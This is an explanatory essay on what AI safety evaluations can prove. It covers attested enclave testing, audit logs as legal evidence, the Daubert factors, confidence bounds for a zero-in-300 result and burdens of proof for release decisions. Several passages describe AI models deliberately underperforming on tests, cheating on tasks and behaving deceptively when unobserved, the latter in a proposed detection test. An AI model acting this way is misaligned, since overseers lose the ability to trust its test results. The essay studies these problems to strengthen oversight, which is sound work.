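With attested hardware, evaluators rely much less on that person's honesty. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the whole test in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The enclave's chip contains a secret key from the manufacturer. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the result, a process called attestation. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm that the enclave is running the software they expect.

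After that check, the developer sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public append-only log. Later, a customer can ask for signed proof that the model answering her is the one the auditor tested.

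This last check would expose the weak point in the invented case, because the hash of the version on sale would not match version B's. The public could learn this without seeing the model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype worked, but it was slow and expensive because its enclave could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. They put the cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors outside the enclave and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure seems too low, because their own prices are $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU, a difference of about 48 times. They expect an enclave with a suitable GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

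Newer hardware has made a larger demonstration possible. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 GPU, and cite a computing overhead of less than 5%. The prompts came from the unused reserve of a closed benchmark belonging to MLCommons, a group that publishes AI benchmarks. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted the prompts and judged the model's answers. The evaluators wanted to keep the prompts from Google, which might otherwise accidentally train on them, and Google wanted to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. The paper describes this as the first such test of one organisation's frontier-class model against another's closed benchmark.

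An outsider benefits fully from attestation only if she can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise, she knows that the enclave ran some fixed program but not what the program does. Trask and colleagues did not achieve this. Some of Google's code was closed to inspection, nobody could independently reproduce the operating system builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement. It is a real improvement on a contractual promise not to look, but Google supplied the model and the cloud as well as part of the proof.

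Everyone involved also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that attackers may extract secrets from an enclave by measuring its power use or timing. It also notes that GPU enclaves did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, which the largest models need. Trask and colleagues used one GPU and left larger clusters to future work. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that customers could not get attested runs of Gemini through Google's ordinary interface, and that OpenAI and Anthropic documented no such service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) mentions partnerships between AI companies and cloud providers to change this, but calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial".

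### When a log can support a finding

An authentic log may still lack the information needed to answer a court's or regulator's question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes that a record can support a yes-or-no finding about particular events involving AI agents only if it classifies the events in the terms the law uses and includes the relation between them on which the answer depends.

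For example, a regulator might ask whether a human could have intervened when an agent deleted a database. The log shows that the deletion happened at 14:03 and that the agent had permission, and it may show that a supervisor was on duty. But she could not have intervened if she had no authority to stop the agent, or only half a second to do it. The record must therefore include who could override the agent at that moment and how long they had. Janssen argues that a bare log could satisfy the logging duty in the EU's AI Act without being evidence that effective oversight was possible.

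The pilot success raises a similar question about whether the model's answer came from the file. Even if the log shows that the model opened the file, the team's explanation is plausible but unproven, because the model might have found the answer without it. Janssen accepts that the criterion does not cover what happens inside a model unless someone has instrumented it. The 300 failures after the team removed the file are probably better evidence for the explanation than the log is. The criterion also does not cover the developer's main claim, a success rate below 1%, because Janssen excludes statistical properties.

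Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have the right structure and still be false. The claim that it is necessary is close to true by definition, because Janssen assumes a log without legal categories or relations and then shows that such a log is not enough to answer questions that depend on them. The practical questions are whether real logs lack these categories and relations, and whether experts can fill the gaps from context.

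To its credit, the report lists what would refute its main claims:

- a finding within its scope that a bare log can support by itself;
- a finding within its scope that remains out of reach even when the record has both the categories and the relations;
- a governance framework already in use that, by itself, produces records with both;
- a legal reading under which bare logging is evidence of effective oversight;
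- a demonstration that the proposed records can capture channels the report treats as beyond them, such as a person carrying information from one screen to another;
- an experiment in which experts with only a bare log answer relational questions as well as experts with the full record.

Janssen has designed that experiment but not run it. Three panels of practitioners would judge the same cases. The first would get a bare log, the second would also get a record of where each piece of information came from, and the third would get both plus the legal categories. Participants could answer "cannot determine", so the researchers could tell unanswerable questions from bad guesses. If the second panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on the legal categories, the criterion would probably demand too much.

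### Records that outsiders cannot get

A developer may have an excellent audit trail but refuse to disclose it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe how this happens in court. The person challenging a system must explain why she needs access to it, but often can't do so without the information she is asking for, and the company can then object that the request is unjustified.

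Their clearest evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and in 21 the court did not compel disclosure. The legal test for scientific evidence made little visible difference. Under the *Frye* standard, which depends on whether experts generally accept a method, one of 13 courts ordered disclosure. Under *Daubert*, under which courts also consider whether the method can be tested and how often it errs, one of four did, but four cases are too few to show much. The remaining order came from Virginia, which has its own standard.

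In the Californian case *Chubbs*, the court thought that published descriptions and validation studies of TrueAllele gave the defence enough information. A New Jersey court took the opposite view in *Pickett*, noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a similar program whose code another court had ordered released. Reviewers of that code found that FST left out some weakly informative DNA data, which its documentation didn't mention and which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. All three orders to disclose TrueAllele's code are relatively recent, and in each case the defence cited errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software.

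The count doesn't show that TrueAllele is faulty, and a court might treat the logs of a safety test differently from source code. But an outsider who doubts the developer's 0 in 300 would face the same difficulty. She suspects that many of the attempts were refusals, and she would need the transcripts to check.

Sometimes the records needed to trace a finding have been lost. In *Mehrara*, a challenge to a Canadian visa refusal, immigration officials had deleted the spreadsheets from their processing tool, as they did every day. The judge doubted that this was best practice but did not order them to stop. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI, the newspapers spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided, then lost the programs and results stored on one of the machines. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI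 blamed how the newspapers had used the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names and folder structure, so the newspapers could not reliably trace where their articles had gone.

Cen and colleagues suggest that judges treat access as negotiable. A judge would first ask whether one side controls evidence that the other needs, then determine the least access that would let the challenger test their claim. The judge would let the company offer a substitute if it is equally useful. For a safety evaluation, a substitute might be a confidential reading of the transcripts or a new test in an enclave. Kirgis and colleagues similarly recommend giving independent evaluators controlled access to logs that developers cannot publish.

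### A sound record of a poor test

Vela and Pellicer's own system shows that a model with an audit trail can still be badly wrong. They built a classifier to identify attacks on computer networks. Before using a model on real evidence, they certified it, froze it and stored its hash, so that anyone could confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested. When they gave the system a recording of ordinary traffic from their own computer, it labelled all 111 events as attacks.

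One cause was that their certification process trained models only to separate normal from malicious traffic, although they wanted models that could tell types of attack apart. (The paper's account is hard to follow here, because the system had sorted those 111 events into two types of attack.) A model with this defect had scored 0.99 out of 1 on its benchmark, which measured an easier task than the one they cared about. A replacement trained on the same data to distinguish 18 categories scored 0.62, but it classified about 87% of the events in the recording as normal.

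The hash of the defective model was correct. The file describing the model contained a clue to the defect, an empty field where the names of the attack types should have been, but a hash check could not flag it because the field was already empty when the model was certified. Similarly, the developer in the invented case could log, sign and attest all 300 attempts, and an outsider could confirm every one. But if the 30 tasks bear little resemblance to what an attacker would do, the outsider has proof only that the developer ran the test.

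## What can a test result prove?

Courts often receive authentic records of unreliable methods. A laboratory can document every step of a bite-mark comparison, for example, although nobody knows how often such comparisons are wrong. American judges therefore examine a scientific method before a jury hears the result.

In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for expert witnesses. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that proposes changes to these rules, lists the test's requirements. The side that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

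Courts judge whether a method is reliable using the factors from *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) lists them in full: whether anyone can test the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control how people use it, and whether specialists widely accept it. Judges apply these factors flexibly, and there is no pass mark.

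In court, a judge decides whether the method behind a piece of evidence is sound enough for the jury to hear it. The other side can still challenge the evidence, and the jury may find it unconvincing. At AI developers, the same few people decide whether a test is sound and what it shows, so they could easily treat the use of a recognised benchmark as settling both questions.

### Asking the same questions of an AI evaluation

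No test result could contradict a bare claim that a model is safe. The claim in the invented case gives a figure, so results could refute it, but the testing method must also be tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, a reference model that evaluators already know has the ability being tested. If the engineers gave their 30 tasks to such a model and it also failed every time, the tasks or the prompts would be at fault, and the original score of zero would not be evidence that the first model lacks the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure works on them.

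An evaluation can err by clearing a dangerous model or by flagging a harmless one. Sampling error is easy to calculate, but the chance that the grader missed a success or the model held back is much harder to estimate. Many developers don't publish even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public reports, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

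Error rates can be high enough to make a method useless. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three ways of hiding a statistical mark in AI-written text so that software can later identify the text. The detectors missed 70% to 83% of unaltered marked passages. After another model paraphrased the passages, the detectors could find almost none of the marks they had found before. Tamim and Khan judged that none of the three methods satisfied more than two of the five *Daubert* factors. They tested only 30 marked passages per method, and the results may not apply to Google's own product because they used an open-source version of its system.

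Peer review is difficult for AI evaluations. Singh and Devi note that vendors' trade secrets can restrict review of forensic AI, and people who test AI for dangerous abilities also have safety reasons to keep their tests private. Journal review would usually take too long, because developers release new models every few months. A panel of specialists who read the transcripts in confidence would probably be more useful.

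Standards for running these tests are still at an early stage, as NIST's draft guidance acknowledged. General acceptance is also a problem, because a benchmark can be popular without experts agreeing that it measures danger. Singh and Devi warn similarly that in forensic AI, a tool's popularity may be mistaken for reliability.

Turning the *Daubert* questions into a score can produce a misleading rating. Tamim and Khan scored methods on 12 criteria, each worth up to five points, and set three conditions that every method had to meet. One method, Unigram, met the conditions and scored 40 out of 60, just enough to be rated "conditionally forensic ready". Yet its detector had missed 83% of marked passages, and it missed the rest once they were paraphrased. The researchers accept that their points system failed in this case.

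### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert testimony, so it does not cover an AI system's output offered without an expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, and argues that no evidence rule squarely prevents this (article abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

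The committee responded with Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the main objections. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, and others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need.

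Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed for the time being. It redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in ordinary cases, but any new version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts on panels held on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from the output of ordinary software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

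The draft is still useful as a list of questions. Its explanatory note would have judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. The judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although validation studies showing a low error rate could justify admitting it.

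The redraft might apply to part of the invented case, because the automated grader's verdicts would probably count as AI output if the developer offered them in court without an expert. The developer would more naturally present the evaluation as a whole through an expert witness under Rule 702.

### What 0 in 300 rules out

The developer claims a success rate below 1%. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would still produce the developer's clean result, failing all 300 attempts, with probability 0.99^300, which is about 4.9%, or one time in 20.

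The 95% upper bound is the success rate, p, at which a clean result would occur exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is 0.99%, so the developer's claim narrowly passes. With 298 attempts it would have failed. The rule of three gives a quick approximation of the bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what one believed before the test.

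A 1% success rate can still mean a great deal of harm if many people try. Over a million attempts, a model at this upper bound would succeed about 10,000 times. The true number might be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 10,000.

A single success would have defeated the claim. With 1 success in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. If the logs showed that the model never opened the answer file in the pilot, the pilot success would belong in the count, and the result would be 1 in 320 with a bound of about 1.5%.

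The assumption that the attempts are independent is doubtful, because the team had the model attempt each of 30 tasks ten times. If the model fails a task once because it lacks a piece of knowledge, it will probably fail the other nine times too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones and the upper bound is roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

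In the extreme case, the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. Ten attempts then give no more information than one, so the upper bound is the one for 30 independent results, 9.5%. The developer cannot estimate the correlation from its own run, because a run with no successes contains no variation. It would need results from another model that sometimes succeeds at these tasks.

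Kaur gives a real example of the same problem in Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged 4 of the prompts. Readers can calculate what share of prompts produced a harmful response, but not what share of responses were harmful, which is what matters to users.

### How much should the result change anyone's mind?

A test result makes success rates above its upper bound unlikely. A reviewer determines how strongly the result supports one possibility over another by comparing how probable the result would be if each were true.

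Suppose the model is either dangerous, with a true success rate of 2%, or harmless, with a rate of 0. The dangerous model would fail all 300 attempts with probability 0.98^300, or about 0.00233. The harmless model would certainly fail them all. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.00233, so this result is about 429 times as likely if the model is harmless as if it is dangerous.

A reviewer who first thought the two equally likely would multiply her even odds by this ratio, giving odds of 429 to 1 in favour of harmless. The remaining probability of danger would be 1 in 430, or 0.23%.

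This evidence is strong partly because the dangerous model has a fairly high success rate. If that model instead succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio would be only about 1.35 to 1, which is very weak evidence, even though the model would succeed about 1,000 times in a million attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the model tries its best. Kaur cites research showing that models can strategically underperform in tests, and Kirgis and colleagues found o3 considering deliberate wrong answers in a transcript. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability, and that a model which hides it fails every time. There are now two ways for a dangerous model to produce a clean result:

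- It hides its ability and fails every attempt: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10.
- It tries and fails every attempt by luck: 0.90 × 0.00233 = 0.0021.

The total is 0.1021, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 10 to 1. Starting from even odds, the remaining probability of danger is 9.3%, about 40 times the earlier figure, although the 300 results are the same.

More attempts would hardly help. They reduce the chance that a capable model tries and fails by bad luck, but not the chance that it hides its ability. If a capable model has a 10% chance of hiding its ability, the likelihood ratio in favor of the model being incapable can never exceed 10 to 1, no matter how many attempts it fails.

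| Chance that a dangerous model hides its ability | Ratio after 300 clean attempts | Highest possible ratio | Remaining probability of danger after 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 429 to 1 | No limit | 0.23% |
| 1% | 81 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 9.8 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 9.3% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |

The 10% is invented, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the real figure. Still, the table suggests that if there is a serious chance of sandbagging, the developer would learn almost nothing from another 300 attempts. It might learn more by training the model on the tasks, which the engineers did not do, because a model that has been holding back may then start to succeed.

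The reviewer's starting estimate also matters. With a 10% chance of hiding, a reviewer who initially put the probability of danger at 90% would still put it at 48% after the test, while one who began at 10% would end at about 1%. They could agree on everything in the working paper and still disagree about release. Even if they agreed on the probability, they would need a standard of proof to set how low it must be.

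### The limit on what a clean result can show

Kaur of APIsec Research Labs generalises this kind of calculation in a July 2026 preprint. Its central idea is an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk within a fixed testing budget. Rescoring or reformatting the result later cannot raise this ceiling, because neither adds information about the model.

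The main comparison is between a model with a given rate of harm and one with half that rate. Kaur chose this because a 50% reduction is, in the paper's account, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. It is a harder distinction than the one between dangerous and harmless in the example above. If the riskier model has a rate of p and the safer one p/2, then n clean attempts favour the safer model by:

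[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]^n

For 300 clean attempts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, this gives only about 4.5 to 1. The number of attempts needed grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer:

| Riskier model's rate of harm | Clean attempts for 2 to 1 | Clean attempts for 10 to 1 | Clean attempts for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
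| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Suites of this size can provide useful evidence about common harms, but are far too small for rare ones. Kaur puts the largest feasible test at 100,000 attempts. If the harm is rarer than about 1 in 72,000, even a clean result from a test of that size would not double the odds in favour of the safer model. Kaur advises developers in this position to stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

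The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about how many attempts a developer could practically run. A developer might be able to run more if each attempt is one short question. But the tasks in the invented case can take two hours each, so 100,000 attempts could require 200,000 hours of running time, and the limit seems high for them.

Developers also need larger tests to show that a new model is safer than an old one. Kaur calculates that they would need about 3,679 prompts for each model, more than any of the eight suites contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 1% to 0.5%.

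The paper claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. At a 1% rate of harm and with 520 prompts, Kaur finds that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. The calculation is correct, but it compares two pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. The riskier model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 attempts and the safer one between two and three, so a single harmful output also favours the safer model. The comparison gives no reason to dismiss a failure. Kaur stresses that a harmful output which testers can reproduce is evidence on a different question, because it shows what the model is able to do. No number of clean attempts can show that the model is unable to produce such an output.

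Better testing can help much more than extra attempts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a team of skilled attackers has a 90% chance of getting harmful output from a dangerous model and a 10% chance with an acceptable one. If the team fails, that result is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence if the dangerous model produced harmful output once in 1,000 attempts and the acceptable one half as often. But if the attackers had a 90% chance with both models, their failure would give no information about which one they faced.

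The attack success rate, which evaluators often report, is therefore a poor guide to the value of a test. Evaluators also need to know how often the same attack works on a model that is acceptably safe. They should count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert tries 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

Kaur acknowledges the paper's limits. The mathematics is elementary, and the basic result for zero events dates from 1983. The paper assumes its rates of harm because developers publish few estimates. The eight suites measure different things, and one tests whether models refuse harmless requests. It is hard to estimate how often an attack works, especially for an acceptably safe model. There is also no agreed way to combine the ceilings of different kinds of evidence in a safety case.

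The main theoretical uncertainty is whether adaptive testing, in which each attempt builds on the last, could detect rare harms with fewer trials than the formulas require. By contrast, Kaur expects the limit to be stricter if the model recognises the test, but does not claim to have proved this. Kaur mentions sandbagging as a caveat but does not quantify it, so the figures in the table above apply to a model that tries its best.

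### When the test is faulty

All these calculations assume that the count of zero successes is correct. In the invented case, the specialist checked only 60 of the automated grader's 300 verdicts and found no errors. If the grader had marked 13 successful attempts as failures, a random sample of 60 would still have missed all 13 about 5% of the time. The check therefore cannot rule out a true success rate of 4.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer could remove this doubt by paying the specialist to mark the other 240 attempts.

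In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark that tests whether models can fix problems in real software. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. That would raise their scores, while the faulty tests would lower them, so a score could be too high or too low.

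Even a test that works as intended may lack construct validity. Kaur compared prompts from two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They are meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer has to argue that the test prompts resemble real attacks, because a clean result on one set of prompts does not rule out any level of failure on another.

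Evaluators may also disagree about what counts as success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each using a different rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust.

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. The right choice depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator testing whether a model can write good software should probably not give credit for cheating. An evaluator testing whether it can get around restrictions might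 regard the cheating as the most important result.

The developer in the invented case set a rule in advance that an attempt succeeds if the model finishes every step "unaided". It did not specify whether an answer the model found in a stray file counts as aid. The team decided that it does, but only after the pilot attempt had succeeded.

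## How much proof should be required, and who should have to supply it?

Suppose the reviewers in the invented case resolve their disputes about the count and agree that the model has a 9.3% chance of being dangerous. They still have to decide whether that is low enough to release it. A reviewer can answer "cannot determine", but the developer still has to decide on launch day whether to release the model. Judges are in a similar position. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge may not decline to rule because a case is unclear, and that rules on the burden of proof determine the outcome when the evidence is insufficient.

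### Why courts have more than one standard

The usual standard in civil cases is that a claim must be more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some civil cases where one side could lose much more than money, such as when a state wants to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. This means the claim must be highly probable. Under the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, jurors must be almost but not absolutely certain. Courts generally avoid attaching percentages to the two higher standards.

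The standards differ because some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly ordering a builder to repay a customer $10,000 does about as much harm as wrongly denying the customer the money. Imprisoning an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, and in the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A higher standard makes wrongful convictions rarer and wrongful acquittals more common, without making the court more accurate.

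The burden of proof combines a duty to produce evidence with a duty to persuade, and the two can fall on different parties. In an English murder trial, a defendant who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it, or the jury will not consider the claim. Once she does, the prosecution must persuade the jury beyond reasonable doubt that she did not act in self-defence.

Lawmakers could divide the duties for AI in the same way. A developer that publishes a system card has produced evidence, but it may not have persuaded anyone. Lawmakers might make a developer publish its test results but leave a regulator to show that the model is dangerous. Or they might ask an outsider who suspects sandbagging to produce some sign of it, such as a transcript in which the model considers answering wrongly, and then require the developer to show that the model did not underperform deliberately.

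### Turning two costs into a bar

Decision theory offers a way to calculate the standard of proof from the losses caused by the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and D the loss from holding back a safe one. For simplicity, correct decisions cause no loss.

- Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H.
- Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D.

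Releasing is cheaper when pH < (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

p < D / (D + H)

If H is 99 times D, the bar is D/100D, or 1%. A reviewer who assumes that the model showed its full ability puts the probability of danger at 0.23%. The expected loss is then 0.23D from releasing the model and almost 1D from holding it back, so she releases it. A reviewer who allows a 10% chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability puts the probability at 9.3%. The expected loss is then 9.2D from releasing the model and 0.91D from holding it back, so she holds it back.

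The same formula can be used for the legal standards if the claim that needs proof is "the model is safe". The 75% figure for clear and convincing evidence is only an illustration.

| Standard for "the model is safe" | Danger must be below | Implied cost of H | Decision at 0.23% | Decision at 9.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 50% | Same as D | Release | Release |
| Clear and convincing, taken as 75% | 25% | 3 times D | Release | Release |
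| Blackstone's ten to one | 9.1% | 10 times D | Release | Hold, narrowly |
| The invented case | 1% | 99 times D | Release | Hold |
| A stricter bar | 0.1% | 999 times D | Hold | Hold |

The two reviewers disagree about the decision only if H is between about 10 and 429 times D. Outside that range, they can leave the argument about sandbagging unresolved.

Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds, which shows how strong the evidence must be. The required likelihood ratio is H/D multiplied by the starting odds of danger. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 100 to 1. In the invented case, she needs 99 to 1. With a 10% chance of hiding, clean results reach at most 10 to 1, so the developer would need a different kind of evidence.

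### Where the rule breaks down

There is no agreed value for H. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests that regulators instead set an acceptable probability for each type of catastrophe. Its examples range from 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. The paper stresses that these figures are illustrations, and it gives no time period for them, whereas American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

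A catastrophe threshold, which limits the chance of disaster, also differs from the 1% bar, which limits the chance that the model is dangerous. A model with a 1% chance of being dangerous would meet the 1-in-100,000 threshold only if a dangerous model had at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. Some people would set H so high for human extinction that no realistic evidence could justify a release.

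Reviewers' starting estimates are just as open to dispute. With a 10% chance of hiding, a reviewer who began at 5% would end at 0.5% and release the model, while one who began at 10% would end at 1.1% and hold it back. A judge can tell jurors to presume innocence, but nobody has similar authority over what safety reviewers believe before a test.

Third parties would bear much of the harm. Suppose the developer expects to bear only a twentieth of H, through lawsuits and lost customers, but all of D. Its own bar rises from 1% to about 17%, so it releases the model at 9.3%, even though it should not when losses to society as a whole are counted. In practice, some of D also falls on outsiders, such as hospitals or network defenders that the model would have helped if it had not been delayed.

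The formula also covers only two choices, but a developer can release a model to a few customers, add safeguards or spend another three weeks testing. If the loss from a three-week delay is a hundredth of D and the extra tests would reliably expose the danger, the probability of danger that justifies waiting drops to about 0.01%. Short delays therefore need much less justification than permanent ones.

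### What happens while the answer is unclear

Some safety frameworks require developers to rule danger out, treating a model as dangerous until the evidence makes danger sufficiently unlikely. Others require danger to be ruled in, so developers treat a model as below a threshold until somebody concludes that it has crossed it. If ruling danger out requires a probability below 1% and ruling it in requires one above 50%, a model with any estimate in between is treated as dangerous under the first approach but not under the second.

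OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. It requires safeguards for systems that "reach" these levels, which seems to mean that a system must first be shown to have reached them. But in February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution.

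OpenAI did the same with Astra at the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and extended its strictest monitoring to all Astra work involving tools. Many of the workloads were still on hold later that month, waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI did not say it believed the model met the threshold until it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, so it had applied the controls on suspicion for 25 days.

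OpenAI uses a similar default for individual alarms. If its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Even with that expense, developers will find it much easier to accept a rule-out design that triggers extra safeguards than one that blocks release.

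In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judges that the model has not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model can help with known weapons without helping with new ones. Still, an outsider would want to know how sure Anthropic had to be to declare the threshold crossed. A 30% suspicion that the model had crossed it would be more than enough if the evidence had to rule out a crossing, but probably not if the evidence had to establish one.

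A company can use both designs, each for different risks. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, required the company to make an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

### Making developers show safety first

Some researchers want developers to carry this burden for every serious risk. *Taking control* (2023) objected that scaling policies built on tests for dangerous capabilities put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they let development continue until a danger had appeared. It proposed banning development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety.

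Wasil and colleagues set out an early and fuller version of the idea in a 2024 paper. Regulators would choose the risk categories and thresholds, and developers would have to show that they stayed below those thresholds. The evidence would cover the model's outputs, internal workings and training, along with the developer's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies.

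One test the paper proposes addresses sandbagging and deception. Researchers would train models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs but for different reasons. Some would follow instructions sincerely, while others would ignore them whenever they inferred that the evaluator was not paying attention. The developer would have to tell them apart using only tools that examine the models' internals. Using 100 models, an unknown number of them deceptive, would make the developer much less likely to pass by guessing. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

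OpenAI adopted part of this approach on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

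卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the process would work. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

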